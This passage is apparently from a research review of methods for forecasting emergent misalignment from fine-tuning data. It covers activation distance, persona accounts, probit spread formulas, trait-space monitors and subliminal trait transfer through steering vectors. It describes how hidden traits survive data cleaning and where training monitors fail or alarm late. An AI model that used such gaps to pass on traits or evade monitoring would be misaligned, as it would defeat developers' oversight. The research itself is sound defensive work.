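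Here h(x) is the activation at the last token of the test prompt and h̄_train is the average for the training prompts.

The team fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They took real user prompts from the website Chatbot Arena and kept the 822 that a small model answered harmfully when told to be evil. An LLM judge scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The team then sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and averaged the scores in each group.

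After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data produced more harmful answers. The Spearman correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, and all 12 correlations were clearly negative. The average was −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the pattern wasn't simply due to nearby prompts being more likely to get harmful answers from any model.

The distance is less accurate for a single prompt than the correlation of −0.73 suggests, because averaging over groups removes much of the noise. Li and colleagues also reported the layer with the strongest correlation in each case, although many other layers showed the same pattern. For the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code, nearby prompts tended to be more open-ended, which may explain part of the result.

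The distance also depends only on the prompts, so good and bad medical advice in reply to the same questions would give the same distances. The measure can therefore help a developer decide where to look for a change, but it can't predict what the change will be.

Small changes in wording can matter more than distance. When the team added random tokens to the end of eight standard questions, harmfulness scores for versions of the same question spanned 52 to 74 points on average, depending on the model. Distance hardly predicted these differences, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but a developer could calculate it only after fine-tuning. Testing several versions of every important question is therefore worthwhile.

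Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also made predictions from activations recorded before fine-tuning. Using the original model's activations on each test prompt, they could explain 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers were. They too needed scores from the fine-tuned model to fit the prediction, and they tested it on prompts left out of the fit.

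The base model's answers to the same questions were less useful for prediction. On the two larger sets of questions, its scores had an average correlation of 0.30 with the fine-tuned model's, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation. An assistant's average trait scores may drift towards its base model's, but the base model's scores evidently don't predict the assistant's scores on individual questions well.

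Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can also cause misalignment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, using either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answer to each question. The lowest-voted answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-voted ones caused some.

### The format of the data

Li and colleagues tested whether the format of training data affects misalignment by rewriting the same content in a different format. For example, they turned a medical question about donating blood into a request to complete a function, with the bad advice in the code. They also turned insecure code into answers to requests for programming advice. Training on advice produced significantly more misalignment than training on code with the same content, and changing the format reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

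The datasets also changed the models' activations in different ways. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the direction associated with misalignment after medical training had an average cosine of 0.77 with the one after financial training, but −0.04 with the one after insecure code. Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from it raised the rate to 15.3%. A developer therefore can't rely on one general misalignment vector to screen every dataset.

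### Does this rule out an evil persona?

Li and colleagues argue that their results refute the popular explanation that emergent misalignment is a switch to an evil persona. They reason that if fine-tuning gave a model such a persona, the model should behave like one prompted to be evil. They compared four models in three conditions: after fine-tuning on insecure code, with a system prompt telling the original model to be evil, and with eight evil answers in the prompt. The table gives the correlation between distance and harmfulness on 2,000 unfiltered prompts.

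| Model | Fine-tuned | Told to be evil | Eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | 0.43 |

Only the fine-tuned models consistently became less harmful as the prompts got further from the training data. This is good evidence against the simplest persona theory, in which fine-tuning turns the model into one evil character who answers every question.

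But the comparison is not entirely fair to the persona account. All three columns use distance from the insecure-code dataset, which the prompted models never saw, so there is little reason to expect their behaviour to depend on it. For the last column, a better test would measure distance from the eight evil answers. The average of −0.08 also combines very different results. When told to be evil, Olmo showed the same pattern as its fine-tuned version, while Gemma showed the reverse.

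Marks and colleagues already allow the Assistant's character to vary between conversations. In terms of Bayes' rule, the weight of each persona would depend on the current prompt as well as on the training examples. A question that resembles the examples would then bring out the malicious character more often than one that doesn't. This explanation fits the results, but it needs an added assumption and doesn't predict how quickly the effect should fade as questions become less similar to the examples.

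The effect of format is harder to explain with the persona account, because the same bad advice should presumably imply much the same author. Perhaps a line of code reveals less about its author's character than personal advice does. A researcher could test this by having the original model rate how malicious the author of each version seems. If the ratings were equal but the effects of training still differed by half, that would be strong evidence against the persona account.

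### How far a behaviour spreads

The line that Mukherjee and colleagues fitted to the spread of bad advice can also serve as a forecast. If p is how often a behaviour appears in the subject used for training and q how often it appears in another subject, the formula for the line is

Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p)

The probit function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β and intercept α are constants for each pair of subjects.

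Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. If a model gives unsafe medical advice 90% of the time after training, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28. The formula gives 0.6 × 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.27, which converts back to a forecast of unsafe advice 61% of the time in the other subject. If the model had learned to give unsafe medical advice only half the time, the forecast would be 31%.

When fitted to all five models together, the line explained at least 90% of the variation for each of 14 pairs of subjects, but it was less reliable for models left out of the fit. In 72 of 90 such tests, it explained more than half of the variation, and in seven it did worse than guessing that model's average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to predict whether bad advice will appear 30% or 60% of the time, but far too large to predict whether a dangerous behaviour will appear in 1% or 5% of answers.

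The formula also requires calibration. To find α and β, someone must first fine-tune several models on the same subject and test them on both subjects. The developer then needs p, which can be measured only after the planned fine-tune, so the formula predicts results on untested subjects from results on a tested one. A developer could still use it beforehand by assuming that the model will learn the behaviour almost completely, which gives a rough upper estimate.

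The calibration and the new tests must use the same judge and scoring rules. Of 547,156 answers about medicine and do-it-yourself projects, 25.4% were unsafe under the team's own criteria, but only 4.3% were misaligned under the criteria from Betley's original experiments. The results still followed a line under both sets of criteria.

Ordinary training choices mostly move a model along the line. More training raises both rates, and the usual ways of restraining training hardly changed the slope. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by varying the learning-rate schedule in training on risky financial advice. Whichever schedule they used, the model never learned the advice equally well with much less spread of harm. The largest reduction in harm at equal learning was about two points on a 100-point scale, measured on 320 questions about harmful topics.

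The choice of layers does change the slope for unsafe advice, and it can make a large difference. Among runs that learned the unsafe advice about equally well and gave it in at least half of their answers, training only the last three layers instead of the first three lowered the rate of unsafe advice in other subjects by a median of 28 percentage points. The same examples can therefore have quite different side effects, so a forecast based on the data also needs to account for how the developer plans to train.

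### Monitoring during training

Developers can also check a model's activations during training, which could let them stop a bad fine-tune before it finishes, although this is not a forecast from the data. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from each original model for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and sycophancy. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the partly trained model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each vector. A statistical model fitted to earlier fine-tunes converted the seven measurements into an expected rate of misaligned answers. The monitor raised an alarm if that rate exceeded 6%.

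On three new datasets, it missed only 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and raised 5 false alarms among 251 safe ones. A single persona vector for evil missed 8 but raised 64 false alarms. Training loss, a measure of how well a model has learned its examples, missed almost half of the dangerous checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment generally rises as training loss falls, but this holds within a single dataset, because a low loss means only that the model has learned its data, which may be harmless.

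In another test, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, training on the safe answers moved the activations 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, but produced almost no misalignment. The size of the movement alone therefore predicts misalignment poorly. The monitor worked better because it also used the balance between the seven traits.

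The alarm gave little advance warning. Across 24 dangerous runs, it went off before the model crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Its main advantage is that checking activations takes much less compute than sampling and judging answers at every checkpoint, so a developer can run the full tests only when the alarm goes off.

The monitor also needs calibration for each kind of model and training. A version calibrated on smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. After recalibration on that model, it missed 16%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration did not fix this.

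### When the data look neutral

Subliminal learning is a hard test for any forecast from training data, because the examples have no visible connection to the trait they teach. In the standard experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves an animal, such as the cat, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They remove any text that refers to the animal, then fine-tune a "student", usually another copy of the same original model, on the lists. The student becomes more likely to name that animal as its favourite.

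*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) explains this with a steering vector. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its activations in a fairly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student trained to reproduce those numbers learns a similar shift. Since the same direction also affects answers about animals, the student acquires the preference for cats. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the lists, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

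This explanation makes some forecasts possible before training. For each of 16 animals, the team steered Qwen2.5-7B with that animal's vector and measured how often the model named the animal. These rates correlated at 0.75 with how often a trained student named the same animal. Steering never worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not learn to prefer them either. Peacocks were an exception, because steering worked well but the student learned the preference only after much longer training.

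To use this method, a developer must know which trait the teacher had. If the data's origin is unknown, the developer could try a list of traits and check whether adding each vector helps the original model predict the examples. Blank and colleagues found that steering with the vector for the teacher's trait usually helped a model predict text from a teacher based on the same model. Steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, which fits the finding that subliminal learning rarely works between different models. The check has not yet been tested on picking out one unknown trait from dozens.

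Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, forecast side effects without choosing a trait vector. They average the original model's activations at the end of each training example, then add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. The method is meant to imitate fine-tuning and takes roughly a fifth of the computing time. They tested it on Qwen3-14B with four datasets that seemed unrelated to the preferences the model learned from them.

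| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The Reagan forecast was in the right direction but far too low, and the New York forecast was completely wrong. Drift seems to explain the New York result, since training on ordinary data lowered that preference even further, to 0.8%, so the New York dataset raised it slightly relative to this control. The researchers also tried several multiples of the average activation and reported the best result for each dataset, whereas a developer forecasting side effects would have to choose one multiple without knowing the result.

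Cleaning the text may not remove a hidden trait. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, found the characters that a teacher with a certain trait used unusually often and prevented it from writing them. The trait often reappeared in other characters. Visible traces are also a poor measure of what a student will learn. Under the widest ban they tested, the outputs of two teachers with different traits remained 81% as distinguishable as before, but how much a student learned fell to about a quarter of its previous level.

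The effect also depends on the training settings. Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning in language models only when they trained a small set of added weights with an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. With full fine-tuning, the same kind of data had no clear effect, so a forecaster could not distinguish these cases by inspecting the data alone.

### Combining a trait map with the data

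A trait map and measurements of the training data have complementary weaknesses. Projection difference, one such measurement, requires a list of traits, which a map can supply. A map alone can't distinguish two datasets that teach the same trait in different ways.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer has two datasets that would each raise cooperation by one standard deviation. In the map, compliance with harmful requests rises by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of cooperation, and neutral training raises compliance by 0.5, so the map's forecast for both datasets is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. But the projection difference for compliance, minus its value for neutral data, is 2 for the first dataset, where people mostly follow orders, and 0.2 for the second, where they sometimes refuse. If earlier fine-tunes suggest that each unit raises compliance by 0.4, the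 forecasts become 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.3 and 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.58. The developer can use the map to identify compliance as a trait worth checking, and the projection differences to see which dataset is riskier.

In practice, the developer could proceed as follows:

1. Use the map to list the traits most strongly associated with the intended change. Add the traits that drift usually affects and a fixed list of rare, dangerous ones such as sabotage.
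2. Calculate the projection difference for every trait on the list, and for neutral answers by the same writer to the same prompts. Inspect the examples that push hardest towards an unwanted trait.
3. Show a sample of the data to a separate language model and ask for side effects that are not on the list.
4. Write test questions for each trait and calculate their distance from the training prompts. Use more questions close to the data, in several wordings, but keep some distant ones in case the change is general.
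5. Fine-tune a small copy or run a short trial, and monitor its activations. Run the full tests if the monitor raises an alarm, and at the end in any case.

The fourth step should not entirely replace random sampling of questions. If a developer tests only the questions most likely to reveal a change, the results will exaggerate how often users would encounter it.

A closer combination would use the training examples to reweight the sampled personas directly. The developer would put each persona's text in the base model's context and calculate L(p), the probability that this persona would write the training answers. The forecast for trait B is then

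Σ w(p) L(p)^τ b(p) / Σ w(p) L(p)^τ

where w(p) is the persona's original weight and b(p) its score on trait B. With dozens of examples, L(p) alone would give nearly all the weight to one persona. The exponent τ (tau), between 0 and 1, prevents this. One could choose τ so that the formula gives the expected change in the trait that the developer intends to train, then use the same value to forecast all the others.

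Unlike the trait's label, this calculation would separate saboteurs from novices in the earlier example of hidden back doors. It could still go wrong if a persona predicts the answers well only because it shares their vocabulary or format. Dividing L(p) by the probability that the persona would write neutral answers to the same prompts should remove some of this error. To test whether the method improves on an ordinary trait map, researchers could train on two datasets that raise cooperation equally but differ in how often the people in them refuse harmful requests. The map would make the same forecast for both, so any success in predicting the difference would have to come from the data.
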